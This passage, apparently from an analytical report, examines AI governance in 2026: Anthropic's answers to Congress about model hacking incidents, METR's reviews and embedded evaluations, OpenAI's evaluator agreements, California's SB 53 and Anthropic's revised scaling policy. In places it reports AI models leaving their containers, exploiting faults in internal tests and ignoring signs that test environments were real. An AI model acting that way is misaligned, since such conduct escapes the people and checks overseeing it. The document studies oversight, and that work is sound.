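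The order of events weakens the case that the letters prompted Anthropic's new research. Anthropic replied two weeks after receiving the question, and it repeated the explanation that its questioners had already challenged. The reply also described experiments that were already under way. In July, before any of the letters, the company had said that it needed more testing to be confident about how its models compared, and that it was discussing an independent review with METR. Much of the new research could therefore have come from an existing plan. The letters may still have made it harder for Anthropic to publish the results with few details.

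New evidence explains the final verdict better, but it does not explain the whole shift. When Anthropic first named two alignment issues on 31 August, it said it had not yet established whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that their surroundings were real. But by then it had the British report, in which an open connection was no excuse, and had spent more time studying the transcripts. The report and the extra study are the most likely reasons for the change in August, and the experiments then turned a tentative judgement into a firm one.

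Preparing for an outside review by METR also helped correct the record before METR had investigated anything. While gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that their first search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident.

The week between the reply and the August post also suggests disagreement or poor coordination inside the company. Staff who deal with Congress may have treated the matter as a question of blame, while alignment researchers treated it as a question about the model. This would be the same division of labour that Grothe-Hammer described on the film set. Critics argued, less charitably, that Anthropic played down the problem when writing to people who might regulate the company. At least one senior Anthropic researcher reportedly called the wording a mistake. In October Amodei agreed that it could have been handled better, according to Mowshowitz's summary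 on thezvi.

### A narrow request and a broad one

Gottheimer asked for one change that Anthropic could make by itself, that its partners could confirm, and that suited its aim of helping defenders. Making the change did not require Anthropic to reveal anything about its own conduct. Casar asked for a lot of information that might embarrass the company or help someone sue it. Some of that information concerned the victims, whose identities Anthropic said it had to protect. No developer could honestly have promised that nothing similar would ever happen again.

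A long list also lets a company choose what to answer. By 9 September Anthropic had published something on many of Casar's points, though often not what he wanted.

| What Casar asked for | What Anthropic had published by 9 September |
|---|---|
| The logs | One transcript, from the Mythos 5 incident |
| Confirmation that there were no other incidents | A search of about 481 million transcripts, which found the fourth incident again and no others as severe |
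| Evidence beyond the models' written reasoning | Reruns, an examination of internal activity, and a retraction |
| How often internally used models had left their containers in the past year | A review of recent internal tests, which found faults that models had exploited but no break-ins outside |
| A guarantee against recurrence | New safeguards, and a warning that gaps in its testing probably remain |

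Anthropic did the most in response to the question that cited its researchers' work and that they could treat as scientific. It did less in response to questions that would have let Congress supervise it, such as the one about the yearly count. This selectivity, like the hidden limit in Fable 5, fits both Luhmann's theory and ordinary self-interest.

Anthropic's replies met the narrow request but not the broad one. Anthropic had begun to grant the narrow request before the letter arrived. The broad request was followed by a public retraction and new tests, though it did not clearly cause them. Getting the count that Casar wanted would probably have required someone with the power to insist on it. In October, after Anthropic reported incidents involving government systems, the White House turned to a reporting mandate, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*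 (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

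## Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Greg Casar could not find out by letter how often Anthropic's models had left their containers, but someone working inside the company with access to its records could, in principle, count the incidents. By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to let in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its staff and internal systems. The best known come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that has tested models from both companies for years. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that donors fund METR, which takes no payment from developers but gets free use of their models.

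In the spring, METR worked from outside Anthropic, reviewing documents the company sent it. METR published enough about one of these reviews for us to trace how Anthropic responded to each criticism.

### A survey of sixteen people

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The fear is that models able to do AI research would help build more capable successors faster than people could make them safe. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, so it could not automate research in general.

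Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests for automated R&D, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The most important survey question, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

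METR began its review on 6 March, when Anthropic sent a small METR team a non-public supplement to the report. The team could question Anthropic staff in a shared Slack channel. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two versions. In the original, the team assessed the report as it stood that day, and in the updated version it assumed that Anthropic would make certain corrections.

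METR's simplest objection was to the survey's answer options. The most reassuring one was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen researchers who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as sixteen who thought it was 0.1%, and a 40% chance is hard to reconcile with a very low risk. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

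The survey's wording also hinted at the expected result. Staff read at the top that their answers would help rule a higher danger level in or out, and the key table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Five people still answered something other than "unlikely". Anthropic messaged them to clarify what they had meant, and reported that they had been judging a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR received only summaries of these exchanges. It saw no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but pointed out that people may find it harder to give a worrying answer in conversation than on a form. METR was sceptical of such surveys in any case, because its experiments with software developers had made it doubt that people can judge how AI affects their work.

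Other objections concerned the reasoning. Anthropic had argued only that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems wrote all the code and ran and analysed every experiment while people chose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed, without argument, that models would automate AI research before they automated dangerous research in fields such as biology.

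METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

Anthropic's agreement with METR let it redact sensitive information and, because the process was still a pilot, veto publication altogether. Anthropic did neither. METR wrote that it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

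### Which criticisms Anthropic answered

The two versions differ by two criticisms out of nine.

| METR's criticism | METR's rating | In the updated review |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant | Removed |
| Anthropic's summary left out the word "modest" | Minor | Removed |
| The lowest answer covered everything below 50% | Significant | Kept |
| Staff may misjudge what AI does for their work | Significant | Kept |
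| Progress could speed up dangerously without full automation | Significant | Kept |
| Anthropic gave no argument that AI research would come first | Significant | Kept |
| Following up with respondents could bias their answers | Minor | Kept |
| The survey's wording could encourage reassuring answers | Minor | Kept |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor | Kept |

Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five people it contacted had never directly answered the question, and the company decided that this person "was clearly answering something different". It would have been accurate to write that fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. METR dropped this criticism because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence and add the missing word "modest".

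Both corrections required only a change of wording. Fixing the design of the finished survey would have required Anthropic to survey its staff again about a model that the public had been using for months, when it already had a more capable model, Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. METR's work came too late to influence any decision to release Opus 4.6, so its remaining criticisms could matter only if Anthropic applied them to later models.

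The evidence on this is mixed. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's survey about Mythos Preview had 18 respondents, one of whom thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher. The sample was only two people larger than before, but Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in early April and may have finished the survey before it saw METR's objections.

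Anthropic's next full account, its August *Risk Report* (2026), has sections on an updated threshold for automated AI research and on changes to how the company redacts and reviews its risk reports. By November, METR staff were discussing whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold of "dramatic acceleration", which a company could reach without fully automating research. So Anthropic's policy covered the danger that METR thought the February argument had missed, though METR's criticism may not have caused the update.

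Anthropic again called the risk from automated research low, but the security blog ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) saw "less conviction" in the claim, since the company's best tests no longer distinguished between models. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by mid-July. METR also thought the public report understated how fast progress was accelerating. It had complained in April that a correct conclusion was weakly supported, and it now also doubted one of the report's main judgements.

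METR's October review covered a different part of the August report, on the risk that models pursue goals of their own, so it does not show whether Anthropic improved its surveys. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reached a similar verdict on that part. They agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic still had a veto over this review and again did not use it.

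All these reviews happened because Anthropic invited them. Its policy promises only to "work towards a practice of" comprehensive outside review, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request such a review but did not request one for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### From reading reports to working inside

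On 7 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first". Two senior researchers still at Anthropic publicly supported parts of his account. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligent model.

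Five days later Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging developers to improve their models more slowly. The first step of his plan was to embed outside evaluators in the leading companies, and he named METR as a suitable one. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would give evaluators employee-like access, according to Mowshowitz on thezvi.

Coxon's resignation may have hastened the essay, but it was not the reason METR came to Anthropic. METR staff had started work there on 12 August, studying how quickly the company's models were improving. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, said the process behind that study had begun earlier in the year. Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) reported that, in the week of the resignation, Anthropic also announced that METR would spend eight weeks investigating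 the four hacking incidents. Anthropic was therefore expanding its existing use of outside evaluators. OpenAI had worked with outside evaluators too, but Altman made his promise in response to Anthropic's, so competition is the most likely explanation for its timing.

The White House soon gave these promises some backing. On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page list of four safety measures that included independent evaluation. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the signatories did not settle how evaluations should work. On 3 December the White House said that the companies are to have internal safety teams and outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If nobody decides what an auditor may see or publish, a company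 could meet the year-end deadline with a very weak auditor.

Amodei had publicly called for evaluators to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had publicly spoken of "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, both companies were still privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors, and discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

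The conflict is real because the same fact can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of danger. Suppose a developer finds a training method that halves the cost of teaching models to write software. Competitors would want to know about it, and so would anyone trying to forecast how capable the next model will be. The evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers: independent control of their findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation.

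On 15 October Anthropic published terms of access for six METR staff. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic likened the six to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto what they publish about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Less established evaluators get weaker terms; SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

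Anthropic thereby gave up a power over METR that it had held in April and kept for the October review. This changed a channel of authority in the way METR had said it wanted. Evaluators had pushed for the change, including in their letter, and Amodei's promise would have made a refusal embarrassing. Press coverage probably mattered less. Anthropic's position in the talks had apparently softened by 8 October, several days before Reuters published its story, although reporters may already have been asking questions.

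### OpenAI's dismissals and its narrower agreements

That autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on its report about the Hugging Face incident. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. He does not say whether the dismissals were justified, but thinks they may discourage other staff from talking openly to evaluators.

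One of the three, Mikita Balesni, later described outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access during Balesni's last week there. Balesni asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. OpenAI's reason for the dismissals is compatible with the researchers' complaint, because a company can have a legitimate confidentiality rule and still make evaluations less informative by enforcing it against the employees who help evaluators most. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in the same week as the dismissals and blamed the company's culture more than any missing rule, according to thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

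On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
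| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo verifies it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo could report this after finding it in the logs. If there were no logs and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

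These arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. The assessors cannot read OpenAI's Slack, most engagements are short, and OpenAI approves individual members of some research teams, as Mother Jones reported. In a statement quoted by ITPro, OpenAI offered only "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Mowshowitz thinks the evaluators are good choices and the projects worth doing, but notes that none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. All three dismissed researchers regard the agreements as a retreat from the September pledge.

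This looks like translation. Critics asked for outsiders who could look wherever they thought necessary. OpenAI restated that demand as four research projects, each with an agreed scope, which is a more generous version of the outside testing it already commissioned. The researchers may well find important things within their scope, but they have no right to look beyond it.

### What access revealed and redaction hid

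METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic, published on 5 November, is the best example so far of what close access can produce. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

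METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, so the evidence that improvement has sped up is much stronger than the evidence for any particular amount.

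METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If progress rose from one unit a year to two, AI would have added 0.8 of a unit, and the rate would have been about 1.2 without it. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

People outside Anthropic could hardly have found this out themselves, because several of the relevant models were unreleased. As thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the internal models' scores make it hard to argue that progress was steady apart from a single jump at Mythos. Someone who saw only the public models' scores could still argue that.

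METR was also able to use better evidence than the survey it had criticised in April, though this evidence still included staff estimates. In informal Slack polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The gap between 12 and 2 shows how misleading a staff survey would be as a measure of the company's overall progress. The employees could still be right about their own productivity, because a company does not speed up twelvefold when each researcher writes code twelve times as fast but still waits for the same experiments.

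The public cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reason, which was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. METR wrote that the public now had to rely on its judgement "more than we consider ideal".

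McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. Anthropic gave much the same reason in June for restricting Fable 5's help with building frontier models. The safety argument may be sincere, but it also justifies withholding almost anything a competitor would want to know.

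Greater access seems to have led to heavier redaction. METR ran a pilot assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March, and noted in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, with a few stated exceptions, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic redacted nothing from the April review. By November METR knew far more of what Anthropic considers secret, so it had more to leave out.

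### How independent the evaluators are

Some security professionals welcomed Anthropic's terms without reservation. John Strand, who owns a security firm, called them "exactly the type of oversight and transparency people have been asking for", quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs also welcomed them, but thought that six people could not audit a company like Anthropic. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to miss whatever they had no time to read.

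The Hugging Face investigation supports Krell's point. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had so much material to examine that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

Other critics think METR is too close to the people it assesses. Blaze Media points to its links with effective altruism, a movement several people around Anthropic have been active in, and to its origins in an organisation led by a former housemate of Amodei's. These ties are a reason to read METR's work carefully, but favouritism is hard to find in what it has published. METR has called one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate and said that a different Anthropic report understated the pace of progress.

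A harder problem is that evaluators need the company's permission to return. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after OpenAI commented on it. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged that a worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, if the report was harsh, had influenced their drafting, editing and redacting decisions. METR refuses payment, which removes one incentive to please a developer, of the kind that researchers tested among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. It still has an incentive to please developers so that they invite it back.

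METR's November findings were also not especially unwelcome to Anthropic. Amodei had been warning that AI was speeding up its own development, and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Fast progress also doesn't embarrass a company preparing to sell shares. A finding that Anthropic had broken its own policy would be a better test of independence. Ajeya Cotra of METR came close to such a finding when she wrote that, from her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

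### Whether an evaluator has changed a decision

Evaluators have changed documents. In 2025, during METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report, both the report and the review went through several revisions as METR asked for more evidence, according to METR's account from the time. Anthropic later wrote that it largely agreed with its reviewers and saw many ways to improve the report and its safeguards.

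Outside evaluators have also changed decisions about their own access. OpenAI first planned to admit the Hugging Face investigators for two days. After they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them a more complete set of transcripts on the last visit. Their request is the most plausible cause, because they asked for something specific and OpenAI had planned to give less. Anthropic's decision to give up its veto has a broader effect because it applies to reports that METR has not yet written, but several pressures contributed to that decision.

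Evaluators can also influence a company before they find anything. Anthropic, for example, came across its fourth hacking incident while preparing for METR. An embedded team is a structural coupling that makes such preparation routine.

There is no public example of either company withholding a model or stopping a training run because of an evaluator's findings. Timing may partly explain this. METR reviewed Opus 4.6 after its release, its August and November work covered models that Anthropic had already trained, and the embedded teams are only weeks or months old. A company also might not announce that an evaluator had persuaded it not to do something.

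The next opportunity at Anthropic is the threshold for automated research. McCandlish promised on 5 November that the company would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood against its policy, along with new safety and security measures. If Anthropic accepts that it has crossed the threshold, METR can reasonably claim some of the credit, but how much will be hard to judge because McCandlish agreed with so many of its findings. At OpenAI, Transluce hopes to begin a second assessment in early 2027, with information about how the company uses test results to decide whether to release a model.

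## Disclosure laws and the rewriting of safety frameworks

METR could compare Anthropic's conduct with a written policy only because Anthropic had chosen to publish one. Since 1 January 2026 California has required large developers to publish such a policy and follow it, and the European Union has similar rules. An outsider who thinks a developer has violated its framework can now accuse it of breaking the law, though the developer writes the framework and can revise it.

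### Promises without a law

In 2023, leading AI companies began making eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and to protect model weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to copy a model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a rubric based on these commitments to score 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

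The researchers scored only public disclosures, so a company with excellent security that said nothing about it got the same zero as one with no security. Outsiders trying to hold companies to the promise also had difficulty telling the two apart.

California's legislature gave a similar reason for SB 53 in the bill's text, which is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that some reported too little or did so inconsistently.

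### What SB 53 and the EU code require

SB 53's main duties apply to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping with weapons such as biological ones, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

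The company must describe in its framework how it sets danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles risks from models that only its staff use. The law does not set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough.

The company must then follow its framework. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, although there is an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, which can be part of a system card. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes.

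Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If an employee responsible for managing these risks reports a serious danger or a violation, the developer may not retaliate. The largest developers must also give those employees an anonymous way to report and update them monthly on the company's response.

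Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called the approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

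The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. One accepted way to meet these duties is to follow the safety and security chapter of the Act's Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories write a safety framework, follow it and submit it to the European Commission's AI Office. Before releasing a model, they also submit a report arguing that its remaining risks are acceptable. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten. They may not retaliate against whistleblowers.

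Under the code, as in California, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. But the developer must consider four dangers that the code names, including loss of control and harmful manipulation, and a regulator reads its reasoning. The Act as passed also allowed the Commission, from August 2026, to fine these developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### A standard the company writes

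Suppose a Californian developer promises in its safety framework to hold back any model that gives useful help with more than 2% of a set of questions about making pathogens. Its next model helps with 3%. Releasing that model would violate the framework and therefore SB 53. But the developer could first raise the limit to 5%, then publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The law does not specify what makes a justification good enough.

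A developer that never set a limit faces even less legal risk. If its framework says only that senior staff will weigh the evidence, it can hardly break the rule unless they ignore the evidence entirely. The company that wrote "2%" has taken on more legal risk than its vaguer competitor, and its lawyers have a reason to advise against such numbers next time.

The disclosure duty still has some value because a developer that wants to loosen a limit has to admit it, and anyone can compare the old and new versions of its framework. Whether this stops a developer depends on how much it fears criticism.

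### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with it. On 19 December 2025 it became the first major AI company to set out its plans for complying with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said that it would also use the framework for other regulation, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, would remain voluntary and could go beyond the law or differ from it.

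California can therefore penalise Anthropic for breaking the compliance framework, but probably not simply for breaking the voluntary scaling policy. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still covers both, so the attorney general might have a case if Anthropic falsely claimed to have followed the scaling policy.

The split is defensible because a company would set easier goals if the state could fine it for missing ambitious ones. But it may leave Anthropic's more ambitious promises in the document that is harder to enforce. Nathan Calvin, in his list of criticisms on thezvi, called the compliance framework weaker than the scaling policy and complained that it contains nothing binding on models used inside the company. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer manages the risks from internal use, but doesn't require it to set limits. Amodei defended the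 arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

In its December post, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety practices "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". Two months later, it openly gave up its best-known commitment, with a long explanation, and SB 53 did not prevent the change.

### The commitment to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which were stricter for more capable models. According to GovAI's summary, the original version committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), published on 24 February, replaced that commitment.

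| | Versions 1.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Anthropic pauses | Anthropic promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Competitors' behaviour | Does not affect the commitment | Determines whether Anthropic promises to delay |
| Standard for more dangerous models | Safety levels, with the higher ones largely undefined | A "strong argument" that risk is contained, as a recommendation to the whole industry |
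| Regular public account | Overviews of past reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk reports and a safety roadmap |

An appendix sets out the promises to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, currently defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

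Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model whose safeguards need four more months of work, and a competitor with weak safeguards is two months behind. Anthropic would have paused under the old policy, but neither promise in the new one applies, because the competitor is close and its safeguards are weak. A pause would also hurt Anthropic most in this situation. Anthropic would still need approval from its board and the Trust if it justified going ahead largely by the competitor's behaviour.

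### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic gave further reasons in an accompanying post. It had hoped that reaching a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its tests were too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Governments had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness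 and growth. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone, since the research organisation RAND had judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

The old policy had influenced what Anthropic built. The company says that it developed better classifiers for blocking help with biological and chemical weapons because the policy required them, and it activated the required protections in May 2025 at reasonable cost. It rewrote the policy before reaching the levels of protection that it expected to be much more expensive. The rule therefore worked when complying was affordable, but we don't know whether Anthropic would have paused if complying had become too expensive.

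The roadmap, one of the two main additions, lists goals such as keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for signs of trouble. Anthropic grades itself on these public goals and may change them, though it says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it failed to meet it. The new policy also requires an outside review when a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Unlike the old commitment, which specified when Anthropic had to stop, the additions mostly require it to explain why it is continuing.

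### Whether the new policy binds Anthropic

Zvi Mowshowitz made that complaint on thezvi, pointing out that the policy no longer has a test that a model must pass before release, and that Anthropic decides for itself whether its arguments are strong. A company that badly wants to release a model can usually convince itself that they are. He also worried that Anthropic would stop maintaining the practical ability to pause. He quoted the forecaster Peter Wildeford's view that voluntary self-governance will have largely failed if Anthropic doesn't meet its own recommendations to the industry, at least while it leads.

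Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, replied to criticism he expected in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic broke a contract, but a weaker one to people who relied on the commitment, because Karnofsky conceded that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself.

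Mowshowitz also asked whether the company had chosen soft goals to avoid violating laws such as SB 53. This is unlikely to be the main reason Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February, because it had already placed the scaling policy outside its compliance framework in December and had little legal exposure left to remove. Its stated worry about competitors is more plausible. If that was the reason, other companies' conduct changed one of Anthropic's most important decision premises without any of them having to ask. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, most recently in July, and has kept the appendix on competitors.

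### When compliance structures define the law

Lauren Edelman's research on American employment law suggests how courts may eventually treat these documents. Congress banned discrimination at work in 1964 but said little about what an employer had to do to comply. Employers created equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which lawyers and personnel managers promoted as the proper way to comply. Judges gradually began to treat these measures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, often without asking whether the measures worked. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, because the organisations that a law regulates end up defining what it requires.

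Edelman and colleagues (2011), in *When Organizations Rule*, tested the idea on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred more to employers' structures over the period. They were most likely to defer when the people suing had little power, and when they had to rule on features of an organisation that nobody could observe directly.

With decoupling, a company's paperwork hides what it does. Edelman described a problem that is harder to correct, in which courts accept the paperwork as the standard. California's statute partly does this already by requiring each developer to follow its own framework. Developers' safety practices are also hard to observe, and Edelman would expect judges to defer in such cases.

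The first alleged breach came within weeks, in early February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against such models deceiving their developer or sabotaging safety research, and accused the company of skipping them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this in the safety report it released with the model. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, but admitted that it had no definitive test and relied on proxies.

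So OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it when releasing a model it covered, chose the tests and judged the results. Calvin said he did not find the wording ambiguous. If a court accepted OpenAI's reading because the company had followed its internal process, the first case would fit Edelman's pattern. The state could argue against this because the statute excuses misleading statements made in good faith but has no such excuse for failing to follow a framework.

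The opposing view is that disclosure gives outsiders something to enforce, and the same case partly supports it. Without a published framework, the Midas Project would have had no promise to cite, and before 2026, breaking such a promise would not have violated SB 53. But the group could only complain, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

### Enforcement through older laws

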